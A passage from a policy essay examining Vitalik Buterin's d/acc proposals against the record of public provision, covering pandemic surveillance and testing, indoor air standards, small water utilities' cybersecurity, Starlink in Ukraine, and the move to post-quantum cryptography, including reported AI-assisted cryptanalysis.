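The worst-case virus that Buterin described to 80,000 Hours has an *R* of 18. Filtering alone would have to remove 1 − 2.5/18, or about 86 percent, of transmission to bring that down to 2.5. If filtering only brought it down to nine, the upper end of what Buterin expected, a further 60 percent cut in transmission would leave an *R* of 3.6, and new infections would still more than triple with each round. This calculation combines two scenarios that Buterin described separately, and against the worse virus he also counted on nose sprays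 and quick vaccines. Still, if filters halve transmission, the 2042 protocol can stop only viruses with an *R* of up to 5, which excludes anything as contagious as measles.

Masks also leak, and people sometimes break the protocol. If following it only halves a person's chances of catching the virus and of passing it on, the multiplier is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.55. Filters would then have to cut *R* to 1.8, which means removing 90 percent of the worst-case virus's transmission.

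All these figures assume that people mix evenly. In practice, people who ignore the tester probably spend a lot of time with others who ignore it. In the extreme case, if the careless 40 percent met only each other, everyone else's caution wouldn't slow the virus among them.

### Who supplies the parts today

| Part of the story | Main suppliers in 2026 | What would have to change |
|---|---|---|
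| Wastewater monitoring | Public sewer utilities and health agencies, with some university and charity programs | Steady money, and routine tests for unknown viruses |
| Shared sequences | Public and university laboratories, using public and nonprofit databases | Protection for scientists who publish without permission |
| Home air testers | University laboratories with prototypes | A cheap device that can recognize a new virus |
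| Filtered buildings | Owners, under building codes that rarely deal with infection | A standard that somebody enforces, and help with the cost |
| Local vaccines | National and regional manufacturers | Many small plants, and regulators who can check each one |
| Voluntary isolation | Individuals, with whatever sick pay they can get | Sick pay for nearly everyone, and advice that people trust |

In the United States, sewer workers collect the wastewater samples, and the CDC has connected local programs in a national system since September 2020. Private laboratories do some of the testing under contract. Stanford and Emory universities run a parallel donor-funded program, WastewaterSCAN. About a fifth of American households aren't connected to a public sewer, so neither program covers them.

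Most of this testing looks for pathogens that scientists already know. To find a new one, a laboratory has to read all the genetic material in a sample and notice that an unfamiliar sequence is becoming more common. SecureBio, a nonprofit, has been developing this method largely with philanthropic money. D/acc is good at supporting that sort of work, but running the method every week in hundreds of towns would require a permanent budget, which even the existing tests have struggled to find.

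The federal government put more than $500 million of COVID-19 relief money into the National Wastewater Surveillance System between 2021 and 2024, according to the Washington Examiner's *CDC wastewater surveillance funding drying up*. The Trump administration then proposed cutting the system's yearly funding from $125 million to $25 million, the campaign group People's CDC reported in *Take Action By Jan 30!* In February 2026, Congress passed a spending act that appeared to secure the system's funding for that year, according to Water Online's *National Wastewater Surveillance System Funding Appears Secure For 2026* (2026). The act did not permanently solve the problem, though; in June, The Sick Times' *Wastewater testing is vital for public health* (2026) reported that the system still relied on a patchwork of funding and had no budget line of its own.

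The American Society for Microbiology and other groups have asked Congress for at least $120 million for wastewater monitoring in fiscal year 2027, or about 35 cents per American. The $100 million that started Balvi would fund the system for ten months at that level. Local health departments, which have to act on the results, have lost much more than that. In December 2026, *Experts Sound the Alarm* (Abramsky, 2026) put the pandemic-response money that states and localities had lost since January 2025 at $11.4 billion. That would pay for 95 years of monitoring at the requested level, though much of it was temporary COVID-19 money.

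Charities also struggle to sustain work that attracts little attention. ProMED, an email service on which experts share reports of outbreaks, alerted its readers to the unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan on December 30, 2019. It belongs to a scientific society and has relied on donations and grants. In 2023 it ran so short of money that many of its moderators stopped work in protest. Buterin thinks better analysis of publicly available information might have detected COVID-19 a month earlier. He expects both governments and hobbyists to do this work, so that no single government could hide an outbreak.

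The history of the first published genome supports his worry about governments hiding information. Zhang Yongzhen's team in Shanghai had sequenced the virus by January 5, 2020, but Chinese authorities had told laboratories not to publish such results. Zhang let a colleague in Australia, Edward Holmes, post the sequence on an open website on January 11. The next day, officials closed Zhang's laboratory for "rectification". The world benefited from a public institution's research because one of its employees ignored the government. More laboratories with sequencers would make such secrecy harder, so d/acc's preference for cheap, open equipment seems right here.

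The pocket air tester is the least developed of the tools in this section. In 2023, Joseph Puthussery and colleagues at Washington University in St. Louis, who had a federal grant, described a machine that detects the COVID-19 virus in room air within five minutes. The machine uses a protein that sticks specifically to that virus, so a software update couldn't make it recognize a different one. A software update could in principle let a portable sequencer recognize a different virus, but someone has to prepare the sample first.

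False alarms would also be a problem. Suppose one room in 1,000 contains the virus, and a tester detects it 80 percent of the time but also beeps in 1 percent of clean rooms. In 10,000 rooms, it would beep correctly in eight and wrongly in about 100. People who put on a mask unnecessarily twelve times out of thirteen will probably stop bothering, and the 60 percent would shrink early in the outbreak, when masks could do the most good. Someone independent also has to check the error rates, which in most countries is a regulator's job.

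Isolation requires no new technology, but it can be expensive for the person who isolates. Louise Smith and colleagues reported in the *BMJ* in 2021 that only about 43 percent of people in Britain with COVID-19 symptoms said they had isolated fully. People with money troubles or children at home were less likely to do so. When Congress required many employers to offer emergency paid sick leave in 2020, Stefan Pichler and colleagues estimated that the requirement prevented about 400 confirmed cases a day in each state where workers had gained new rights. So the "voluntary" part of the 2042 story would probably work best with a mandate on employers or a payment from the state.

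### The CDC's test kits and the Seattle Flu Study

In early February 2020, the CDC sent its new coronavirus test to public-health laboratories around the United States. Many of them found that it gave positive results on samples of clean water. The agency later traced the problem to contamination and a design flaw. Meanwhile, the emergency declaration meant that other laboratories needed FDA authorization before they could use their own tests. The FDA relaxed this rule on February 29.

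The kits had gone out about 23 days earlier, long enough for infections to grow about fiftyfold if they double every four days. South Korean officials met with test manufacturers on January 27, when the country had four known cases, and approved the first commercial test about a week later. By the end of February, South Korea had tested more than 70,000 people. Private companies made the tests, but a public agency gave them a reason to start early and approved the first one quickly.

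The Seattle Flu Study, which Bill Gates's private office funded, was already collecting nasal swabs from people with coughs and fevers. Helen Chu, an infectious-disease doctor at the University of Washington, and her colleagues asked to test the swabs for the coronavirus. Officials refused because the research laboratory wasn't certified to give patients results and participants had agreed to a study of flu. The team began testing anyway on February 25 and soon found the virus in a local teenager who hadn't traveled, which was some of the first evidence that it was spreading in the area. Within days, regulators told the researchers to stop.

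This is perhaps the best example of Buterin's complaint about regulators. Officials had reasonable concerns about consent and the harm a false result can do, but they applied rules meant for ordinary times while the virus was spreading. The government had the power to forbid tests but lacked the competence to make a working one itself. More money for the CDC would not have fixed this by itself, because the agency had a monopoly and one bad batch therefore became a national failure.

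The Seattle team's later work shows that it needed the state to act on its results. In March it joined the county health department to run a home-testing program, which meant the results could go to people able to trace contacts and warn nursing homes. The FDA interrupted that program too, in May, over its approval for home swabs. The best arrangement would probably have been a working national test and standing permission for competent laboratories to use their own.

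### Taiwan's masks

Taiwan's response combined a very active state with volunteers who knew how to use government data. On December 31, 2019, a health official who had seen posts about Wuhan on a Taiwanese internet forum raised the alarm. Taiwan wrote to the WHO that day and began checking passengers on flights from the city. In late January, the government linked its health-insurance records with immigration records, so doctors could see from a patient's insurance card whether the patient had recently been to an affected area.

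Masks ran short almost at once. The government banned exports, bought machines for private factories, sent soldiers to help run them, and rationed masks through pharmacies using the same insurance cards. Production rose from less than two million masks a day to more than ten million by April. Howard Wu, an engineer in Tainan, had made an online map where people could report which shops still had masks. Audrey Tang, then the digital minister, arranged for the government to publish each pharmacy's stock, and volunteers used the data to build more than a hundred maps, chatbots and other tools.

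Taiwan's volunteers saved people a lot of pointless walking by mapping mask supplies, and a ministry working alone would probably have produced one mediocre app. But the maps were useful only if there were masks to find. Of the four roles of public provision, the state took on buying, mandating and operating, and it also released information that other governments keep to themselves. Critics and supporters of d/acc can both cite Taiwan, but each would be leaving out half of what happened.

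Taiwan had recorded only seven COVID-19 deaths by the end of 2020, in a population of nearly 24 million. Being an island helped, as did the memory of SARS. The controls were intrusive. The government used phone signals to check that people stayed in quarantine and fined those who left, though it paid people in quarantine a daily allowance. But more than 10,000 people died in 2022, when the Omicron variant spread widely and many older people were still unvaccinated.

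### The RECOVERY trial

Britain handled much of the pandemic badly, but its National Health Service (NHS) was very well suited to testing treatments. Peter Horby and Martin Landray at the University of Oxford designed the RECOVERY trial in March 2020 and enrolled the first patient nine days after they drafted the protocol. About 175 NHS hospitals had joined by the summer. A nurse or doctor filled in a short online form, a computer assigned the treatment at random, and the researchers used national records to find out who had survived.

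In June they announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths among patients on ventilators from 41 to 29 percent, or one life saved for every eight treated. The drug also helped patients who needed oxygen, but not those who were breathing normally. NHS England estimated in March 2021 that the drug had saved about 22,000 lives in Britain and a million worldwide, although the worldwide figure is rough. The same trial showed that hydroxychloroquine, which doctors in many countries were giving to patients, didn't work.

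Dexamethasone had been off patent for decades, so no company could expect to make much money by testing it for COVID-19. A trial needed thousands of patients and a funder that didn't seek a profit. Many places had enough patients, but hundreds of independent teams each started small trials. Kevin Bugin and Janet Woodcock of the FDA reported in 2021 that only about 5 percent of the treatment groups in the COVID-19 trials they reviewed belonged to randomized trials large enough to give a useful answer. Decentralization wasted a great deal of effort here, because getting useful answers required someone to persuade hospitals to study the same question.

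Private donors can pay for this kind of work too. Fast Grants, a program that Tyler Cowen helped set up, partly funded the TOGETHER trial in Brazil, which tested cheap existing drugs on people who weren't yet in the hospital. In 2021 the trial's researchers reported that fluvoxamine, an antidepressant, reduced the share of patients who needed hospital care or a long stay in an emergency unit from 16 to 11 percent. Donors supplied speed and some independence, but the researchers recruited most of the nearly 1,500 people in that comparison through public clinics that the Brazilian state had already built.

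### What the cross-country studies found

Individual cases are easy to cherry-pick, so it helps to compare many countries. *COVID-19 and the state* (Gisselquist and Vaccaro 2022) found that countries with greater state capacity had fewer cases and deaths up to November 15, 2020, once it controlled for national income, the age of the population and the amount of testing. Without those controls, the evidence looked bad for the critics of d/acc. Countries with more effective states had worse reported outcomes on average, and the United States and Britain, which had ranked first and second for epidemic readiness in the 2019 Global Health Security Index, both had very high death tolls.

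One reason for the reversal is that weak states don't count their dead. Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024), in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, compared reported deaths with modeled totals. They estimated that high-income countries had reported about 75 percent of their COVID-19 deaths by the end of 2021, and countries in sub-Saharan Africa about 9 percent. Two countries that each lost 1,000 people per million would therefore have reported 750 and 90. After correcting for this, and for age and income, Ledesma and colleagues found that a 10 percent higher preparedness score went with a 16 percent lower death rate in the first 100 days. By 300 days the figure was 10 percent, and it was barely distinguishable from zero. (One of them works for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helps produce the index.)

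The link between preparedness and death rates also depends on when it is measured. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, looked at major EU countries and Britain and found that better-prepared countries had higher death rates early in the pandemic, with a correlation of 0.52. The correlation had vanished by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it was −0.55. The virus may have reached well-connected countries first, and by mid-2021 differences in governments' ability to vaccinate people had begun to show.

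The strongest evidence against the preparedness scores comes from *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, a *Lancet* study of 177 countries and territories by Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022). They estimated infections and the share of infected people who died between January 2020 and September 2021. They adjusted both figures for factors governments can't easily change, such as age, altitude, season and income, then tested 28 other measures one at a time. Neither the preparedness scores nor measures of health-care capacity were associated with fewer infections or a lower death rate among infected people.

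Countries with more trust, both between people and in government, had fewer infections, as did countries with less corruption. Bollyky and colleagues calculated that, if the link is causal, there would have been 40 percent fewer infections if every country had at least as much trust between people as Denmark. The same calculation for trust in government gives 13 percent. But about 61 percent of the variation in infections remained unexplained, so these figures should not be treated as a formula for reducing infections.

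Other studies found lower COVID-19 death rates in countries with more effective governments. *State capacity in responding to COVID-19* (Serikbayeva, Abdulla and Oskenbayev, 2020) sorted up to 141 countries into high, medium and low groups by the share of confirmed cases that had ended in death by May 21, 2020. It used the World Bank's government-effectiveness score, which ran from about −2.5 to 2.2 in its data. In its fullest model, a country scoring one point higher had about 54 percent lower odds of being in the high-fatality group. *Covid-19 mortality is negatively associated with test number and government effectiveness* (Liang, Tseng and colleagues, 2020) reached a similar result.

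Deaths per confirmed case is a poor measure, though, because it depends on how many cases a country finds. If 100 people die and a country has found 2,000 cases, the rate is 5 percent. If it tests more and finds 10,000, the rate falls to 1 percent, even though the same number of people died. Effective governments may have looked good partly because they found more mild cases. Serikbayeva and colleagues included a measure of testing policy, but it recorded how early and widely a government offered tests, not how many it carried out.

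The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Preparedness scores and government-effectiveness scores measure different things, since a country can have an excellent plan and fail to carry it out. The studies also treated income differently. Bollyky and colleagues removed the effect of income before testing anything else, which probably removed some of the effect of good government too, because rich countries usually have more effective governments. Serikbayeva and colleagues didn't control for income, so their result may include some of the benefit of being rich. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, had the same difficulty with income in a study of 59 countries. Better-prepared countries had fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, but the link was weaker among rich countries alone and among emerging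 economies alone. Higher scores for early detection were still associated with lower mortality in 2021.

Trust and capacity also multiply each other's effects. Suppose one government finds 80 percent of infected people but only a quarter of them isolate, while another finds 40 percent and three-quarters of them isolate. The first gets 20 percent of all infected people to isolate and the second gets 30 percent, so the less capable government does better. Comparing only their testing would suggest that capacity was useless, even though either country would benefit from more of it.

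Comparisons within one country avoid some of these problems, because the regions share a national government and a currency. *State capacity impact on COVID-19 mortality in Brazil* found lower mortality where primary care was better and where health managers had more schooling. This is modest evidence for the critics, and it concerns ordinary local competence more than emergency powers. The results on trust somewhat favor Buterin, since a mandate that angers people may make them less willing to cooperate next time, but nobody has shown that trust can replace the people who run the tests.

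### Water companies and city governments

In his 2023 essay, Buterin compared Balvi's work on clean air with the nineteenth-century water engineers who defeated cholera. The comparison is good, but most of those engineers ended up working for governments.

Private companies supplied London's water for most of the nineteenth century. In 1854 the physician John Snow compared two that served the same streets. The Lambeth company had moved its intake upstream, away from the city's sewage, while the Southwark and Vauxhall company still drew dirty water from the Thames. Over seven weeks, cholera killed 37 people per 10,000 houses supplied by Lambeth and 315 per 10,000 supplied by its rival. Snow did this work on his own initiative, using addresses from the government's register of deaths. An 1852 law had already required the remaining companies to move their intakes by 1855. Customers couldn't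 taste cholera, and few could change supplier, so competition put little pressure on a careless company.

Sewers needed even more public authority, because a household that drains its waste into the river mostly harms people downstream. After the "Great Stink" of 1858, Parliament let London's new public works board borrow £3 million for a sewer system. In the United States, private companies built many of the early waterworks, but by the end of the century most of the largest cities owned theirs and paid for them with bonds and local taxes.

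The number of lives that clean water saved is uncertain. In 2005, David Cutler and Grant Miller studied mortality in 13 American cities from 1900 to 1936, comparing cities that began filtering and chlorinating their water at different times. They estimated that clean water explained nearly half of the fall in total mortality and three-quarters of the fall in infant mortality, and that its benefits were 23 times its cost. Mark Anderson, Kerwin Kofi Charles and Daniel Rees later studied 25 cities with data through 1940 and traced part of the earlier result to errors in the data. They concluded that water treatment and the other measures they studied, such as sewage treatment and milk standards, had contributed little to the decline in total or infant mortality, although filtration did reduce deaths from typhoid.

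In a 2019 article, Marcella Alsan and Claudia Goldin give a middle estimate for the Boston area between 1880 and 1920. They found that clean water and sewers together explained about a third of the decline in child mortality, and that each worked much better with the other. Massachusetts had created regional districts to build them because a town alone couldn't protect its water from its neighbors' sewage.

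Cutler and Miller's large estimate is therefore shaky, and neither Buterin nor his critics should use it to promise a similar gain from clean air. There is firmer evidence that the work of cleaning city water was mostly public, and that much of it was decentralized. Hundreds of city governments raised their own money, hired their own engineers and copied what worked elsewhere. Supporters of d/acc have no obvious reason to object to that, since residents could vote out a mayor who ran the waterworks badly, although they couldn't opt out of paying for it.

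### Clean air in 2026

Indoor air has to be cleaned room by room, whereas a city can clean everyone's water at one plant, so building codes are a better model for clean air than waterworks. In 2023, after encouragement from the White House, a private society of heating and ventilation engineers called ASHRAE published Standard 241 for controlling infectious aerosols. It sets how much clean air each person should get when infection risk is high, whether the air is brought in from outdoors, filtered or treated with germ-killing light. For a classroom it sets 40 cubic feet a minute per person, compared with the roughly 15 that ordinary American standards require.

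ASHRAE can't make anyone follow its standard. The Clean Air Act covers outdoor air, and no federal rule in the United States limits airborne germs in ordinary buildings. Belgium passed a law in 2022 on air quality in places open to the public, with carbon dioxide meters to show how stale the air is, but it has been slow to bring the law's requirements into force. Lidia Morawska, who organized the 2020 appeal to the WHO about airborne spread, and a large group of colleagues proposed mandatory limits for public buildings in *Science* in 2024. They suggested a carbon dioxide limit of 800 parts per million and 14 liters of fresh air per second for each person. Most governments still treat such figures as advice.

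Even full compliance with Standard 241 wouldn't contain the worst-case virus. In a well-mixed room, the amount of virus people inhale is roughly inversely proportional to the supply of clean air, so going from 15 to 40 cubic feet would cut the amount inhaled by about 63 percent. If transmission fell as much everywhere, an *R* of 18 would drop to 6.8, and the 60 percent reduction in Buterin's story would lower it to 2.7. Removing 86 percent would take about seven times the usual amount of clean air everywhere people catch the virus, including their homes.

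The cost of the more modest standard is easier to estimate. A class of 25 needs 1,000 cubic feet a minute. If ventilation supplies 375, three good portable purifiers can provide the rest. At $200 per purifier, equipping roughly three million American classrooms would cost $1.8 billion, and new filters might add $450 million a year. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that many of the missing defenses need "zero authoritarianism and maybe at most $5 billion of government money". His acknowledgment that governments would pay for some of this is welcome, but $5 billion would run out quickly if it also had to cover offices, buses, restaurants and other countries. Somebody would also have to change the filters every year after the grant ran out.

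Far-ultraviolet light might clean indoor air with less equipment. It kills airborne germs, and at its usual wavelength of 222 nanometers it barely penetrates skin or the surface of the eye. In 2022, Ewan Eadie and colleagues reported that far-ultraviolet lamps in a room-sized test chamber had reduced airborne bacteria by 98 percent. They calculated that this was equivalent to replacing the room's air 184 times an hour. That is more than enough for the worst-case virus in shared air, though a lamp can't do much about someone coughing directly at you.

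Companies already sell the lamps, but researchers are still studying the ozone they produce and the effects of years of exposure. Nobody yet has good evidence of how many infections the lamps prevent in ordinary life. In 2025, *JAMA Internal Medicine* published a randomized trial of ultraviolet air-cleaning appliances in four Australian care homes. Respiratory infections were about 9 percent lower on the main measure, a difference that could have been due to chance. Residents also caught infections in rooms without appliances, so the trial provides little evidence about the effect of installing lamps throughout a building.

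A convincing trial would need hundreds of schools or care homes, half of them with lamps, and several winters of records. A lamp manufacturer has little reason to pay for that, because a good result would help its competitors just as much. A donor could afford the trial, but a public school system or health service already has the buildings and the absence records, and could organize it the way the NHS organized RECOVERY.

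## Who hardens power, water and computer networks

Power grids, water plants and computer networks need routine upkeep, as air filters do, but they must also withstand deliberate attacks. Buterin mostly proposes making individual households and devices harder to disable. This works well for some systems but hardly protects a town's water supply.

### Batteries, phones and proofs

Buterin wants people to be able to live comfortably without depending on long international supply chains, and he notes that tools for this are unlikely to help an attacker. In 2025 he added that solar panels and batteries are "amazing for decentralization and physical resilience".

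After Hurricane Maria wrecked Puerto Rico's grid in 2017, some residents waited about 11 months for power. More than one in ten households have since installed solar panels, usually with batteries. In 2025 the grid operator paid the owners of tens of thousands of home batteries to supply electricity when the power plants couldn't keep up. Most of these households bought or leased the equipment themselves, as d/acc supporters would hope. But home batteries can't run a town's sewage pumps, and poorer households couldn't afford the equipment. Congress created a $1 billion fund for those households in 2022, but the Energy Department later moved $365 million planned for solar to grid repairs.

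For computers, Buterin favors secure chips and hardened operating systems. He also likes the shift from downloaded programs to web apps, because a browser stops an app from reading whatever files it wants. Companies already sell much of this. Verified software, which comes with a mathematical proof that the program does what its specification requires, has been much more expensive. In 2009 a team at NICTA, a mostly publicly funded Australian research center, finished such a proof for seL4, the core of a small operating system. seL4 had about 8,700 lines of code, and the work took roughly 20 person-years. At that rate, a million lines would take about 2,300 person-years.

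AI should make it much less expensive to prove software correct, since models can now write proofs that a computer checks. But the cryptographer Matthew Green warned on his blog, Cryptography Engineering (2026), that such proofs are very sensitive to the wording of the theorem, and that checking the wording often takes a human expert. For example, a pump controller could provably follow its specification and still add too much chlorine, because the specification set no limit.

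In early 2024 Buterin said he was excited about using AI to verify code and find bugs, because bugs were probably Ethereum's biggest technical risk. People who keep their savings on Ethereum have an obvious reason to pay for that work, while the owner of a water plant has less reason to pay for it.

### Whose loss it is

Suppose an attack on a small water utility would cost the utility $50,000 in repairs and overtime, and cost the town another $1 million as restaurants closed and families bought bottled water. The chance of such an attack is 5 percent a year, and protection that would stop four out of five attacks costs $10,000 a year.

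| | Utility alone | Utility and town |
|---|---|---|
| Damage from one attack | $50,000 | $1,050,000 |
| Average damage per year | $2,500 | $52,500 |
| Damage that protection prevents per year | $2,000 | $42,000 |
| Cost of protection per year | $10,000 | $10,000 |

A utility that counts only its own losses won't spend $10,000 to save $2,000, even though the spending would leave the utility and town together $32,000 better off. Economists call the damage to everyone else an externality. A town-owned utility should in principle count residents' losses too, but a council that raises water bills to prevent an attack gets little credit when no attack comes.

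"Why Information Security Is Hard" (2001), by the security researcher Ross Anderson, compares how American and British banks handled disputed cash withdrawals. American banks had to refund the customer unless they could prove the customer wrong. British banks could more easily blame the customer, so they grew careless and suffered more fraud despite spending more on security.

Texas had the same problem with electricity. After a freeze in 2011, federal regulators recommended that power plants and gas suppliers protect their equipment from the cold, but Texas didn't require it and many owners didn't do it. In February 2021 a worse freeze cut power to more than 4.5 million homes and businesses, and the state counted 246 deaths. Owners of frozen power plants lost some sales, but the greater harm fell on customers who lost their heating. Texas then made winter protection compulsory, with inspections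 and large fines, and its grid operator got through the next several winters without ordering blackouts. Those winters were milder, so the mandate may not be the only reason.

In *Cyber chief*, a November 2026 statement, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) similarly blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving organizations exposed. Buterin's proposal to make owners liable when an AI hijacks their equipment would give some of these organizations a reason to spend more, but it would have less effect on a town that couldn't pay the damages.

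### A town with two employees

In late July 2026, intruders got into more than 30 water systems in Minnesota, and about a dozen states then reported similar activity, according to SiliconANGLE's *DEF CON hackers launch Water Watch Center to defend small water utilities* (2026). Officials suspect Iran but haven't confirmed it. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, and 91 percent of them serve fewer than 10,000 people. Most of these have no security staff or budget to hire any.

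They mostly need basic protection. Someone has to change default passwords, turn on multifactor authentication (proof of identity beyond the password), and write down what to do in an attack. Someone also has to list the equipment on the network, because contractors often install devices without documenting them.

DEF CON Franklin sends volunteer security experts to do this work for free. The DEF CON hacker conference runs it with the University of Chicago and the National Rural Water Association, a trade group. It recruited nearly 450 volunteers. Cybersecurity Dive reported that between its launch in November 2024 and the summer of 2026, it sent 27 of them to 21 utilities in seven states. At that pace, about one utility a month, reaching all the small utilities would take more than 3,000 years.

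Franklin has enough people willing to help, but utilities have trouble accepting the help. Franklin's founder, Jake Braun, described one utility with two employees, one of whom also ran the town's Fourth of July parade. Some utilities dropped out because they had lead pipes to deal with. Security companies' free offers often required an expensive device or a consultant to interpret the results, and Braun called them "free like a puppy". In *Water Utilities Need Cyber Support*, the nonprofit Cyber Readiness Institute likewise concluded from its own pilot project that utilities need hands-on help as well as free tools.

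The volunteers' help sometimes spread beyond the places they reached. Chelsie Johnson runs public works in Wilder, Idaho, which has about 1,500 people. After a few meetings with a volunteer, she showed her counterparts in neighboring towns how to set up multifactor authentication. D/acc relies on this kind of copying, which in this case cost almost nothing.

In August 2026 Franklin announced that it would also pay five companies to monitor small utilities' networks. Craig Newmark, the founder of Craigslist, provided the first money. If monitoring cost $5,000 per utility each year, covering every small system would cost about $230 million a year, more than twice the sum that started Balvi. Braun doesn't expect donors to pay that. "Eventually, the federal government has to step in and pay for this," he told Cybersecurity Dive. Congress already funds technical help for rural water systems through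 the association, so he thinks lawmakers could increase that funding.

The federal government has so far moved in the other direction, cutting the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps owners of important infrastructure defend themselves. Before the cuts, CISA scanned utilities' internet-facing systems for free, sent them weekly reports, issued alerts and had regional advisers who could visit. It also funded a center that shared warnings with more than 18,000 state and local bodies. CISA's staff fell from about 3,400 at the start of 2025 to about 2,400 by the end of that year. It kept offering the scans, but it stopped funding the center in September 2025, and the center began charging its members. In 2026 the White House proposed cutting the agency again. CISA still helped run the response to the Minnesota intrusions.

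Restoring CISA's budget wouldn't be enough, because a weekly report doesn't help a town where nobody has time to read it. What small utilities lack most is local capacity. According to the American Water Works Association, water groups urged Congress in 2026 to pass a bill that would add cybersecurity to a federal program of "circuit riders", technicians who travel between rural systems. That seems to suit small utilities better than more alerts.

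An unfunded cybersecurity mandate has already failed. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency told states to check cybersecurity when they inspected water systems. Three states sued, joined by the American Water Works Association and the National Rural Water Association, arguing partly that state inspectors lacked the expertise. A court blocked the rule and the agency withdrew it. Their objection was self-interested but partly right, because fining a two-person utility doesn't give it the skills it lacks.

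### Starlink in Ukraine

Starlink, Buterin's example of resilient infrastructure, put Ukrainian hospitals, local governments and soldiers back online after Russia attacked the country's communications in 2022. Its small satellite terminals work without local cables or cell towers.

Governments paid for much of Ukraine's Starlink service. The American aid agency USAID delivered 5,175 terminals, including 1,508 it had bought and 3,667 donated by SpaceX, Starlink's owner, according to The Star's *USAID failed to monitor uses of Musk's Starlink terminals sent to Ukraine* (2025). Poland spent about $84 million on some 24,500 terminals and their monthly fees, according to Polskie Radio's *Poland spends PLN 323 million on Starlink for Ukraine* (2025). By February 2026, it had supplied more than 29,000. SpaceX itself relied on contracts from NASA and the Pentagon as it grew.

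Paying for Starlink didn't give these governments control of it. In 2022 Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, refused a Ukrainian request to extend coverage to Crimea for an attack on Russian ships. In 2025 he wrote that Ukraine's "entire front line would collapse if I turned it off", as quoted in PAP's *Poland pays for Starlink terminals for Ukraine, says FM*. He soon promised never to do so. When Poland's foreign minister suggested in August 2025 that his country might rethink paying about $50 million a year, The Kyiv Independent described Ukraine's access as at risk. Poland had little leverage because withholding the money would mostly have hurt Ukraine, which it was trying to help.

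In October 2026, Ukraine's terminals for Starshield, the military version of Starlink, began losing their connection when they moved quickly. Nobody had warned the army, and units canceled missions, according to The Record's *Ukraine says Elon Musk's Starshield service restored after restrictions disrupted drone missions*. The limits also affected drones that intercept Russian attack drones. Musk wrote that the US government owned and controlled Starshield. President Trump denied ordering any slowdown, and his officials pointed to SpaceX. ABC News' *Ukraine says Starlink satellite access is fully back after weeklong disruption* (2026) reported that full speed returned after more than a week, following talks between Ukraine's president and American officials.

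Starlink's ground terminals are dispersed, but control of its satellites is very centralized. Russia can't disconnect Ukraine by destroying a few buildings, but someone in California or Washington can slow the service, and Ukraine couldn't establish which. Buterin warned in 2023 about "weaponized interdependence", in which whoever runs a choke point uses it to exclude others. By that standard, Starlink is a great defensive technology but fails his test of decentralization.

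The obvious remedy is several competing networks, but few companies can afford thousands of satellites. The European Union is planning its own system, IRIS², which will cost about €10.6 billion, mostly from public budgets, and is due to begin service around 2030. Buterin could reasonably call this decentralization, even though a critic of d/acc would call it public provision.

### An open competition for new codes

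A set of encryption standards is the best example of public provision and openness working together. A large enough quantum computer could break the encryption that protects most online traffic. In 2016 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, invited cryptographers worldwide to propose replacements, called post-quantum cryptography.

NIST received 82 proposals from 25 countries. It accepted 69 as complete, published the designs and invited everyone to attack them. It cut the field to 26 in 2019 and to 15 in 2020, explaining its choices in public reports. In 2022, Ward Beullens, then at IBM Research in Zurich, broke a finalist called Rainbow with an ordinary laptop. Later that year, two researchers in Belgium broke another candidate, SIKE, on a single processor core. Both were broken before anyone depended on them to protect the internet. NIST published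 the first three standards in August 2024, and in 2025 it chose another algorithm as a backup because it used different mathematics.

NIST had reason to work in the open. In 2006 it had approved a random-number generator promoted by the American National Security Agency (NSA). Researchers soon noticed that whoever chose the generator's constants could have built in a back door. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 strengthened that suspicion, and NIST withdrew the generator the next year. The episode fits Buterin's claim that the center can be the source of risk. NIST also ran the later competition from the center, but outsiders could check every step.

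The state's contribution was fairly small but hard to replace. Universities and companies did most of the design work, some of it with public grants. NIST ran the process for eight years and made a choice that nearly everyone accepted. Without a common choice, a browser maker and a bank might each pick an excellent algorithm and find that their systems can't communicate. Federal agencies have to follow the standards, while most private companies adopt them voluntarily.

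AI has made this kind of testing much faster. NIST is still evaluating further signature schemes, which prove who sent a message. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that researchers using one of the company's models had significantly weakened one candidate, HAWK. The work took about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*, and affected no system in use. Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at this, because the world is still choosing its new algorithms.

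### The December 2026 disclosure

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet today while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The companies say the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and pose no immediate threat to the public. They told the US government first and are keeping their methods secret. Both plan to move their systems to the NIST standards by mid-2027, years earlier than they had intended.

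Three US agencies, including the NSA and CISA, had already mentioned the discoveries on December 2. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, reported that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", while the NSA separately urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move. The two statements are compatible, although Kobie (2026), in *Confused by warnings?*, presented them as contradictory. Spies collect encrypted messages now to read them later, which matters far more for military secrets than for a shopping order.

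Britain's response was calmer. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed the discovery was new and valid but said the public shouldn't worry about their bank accounts. The agency kept its existing deadline of the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems, and he stressed that it wasn't optional. About 70 percent of British internet traffic already uses post-quantum encryption, largely because browser makers and big websites switched it on without users having to do anything.

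Supporters of d/acc have reason to be uneasy that only two companies and a few governments know which algorithms are weak, and everyone else has to trust them. Even Britain learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. The secrecy seems justified for a while, because publishing the details now would help attackers. It is also much easier to accept because NIST worked on replacements in public. A bank in Kenya doesn't need to know what the two companies found, since it can download a replacement that cryptographers around the world have spent years trying to break.

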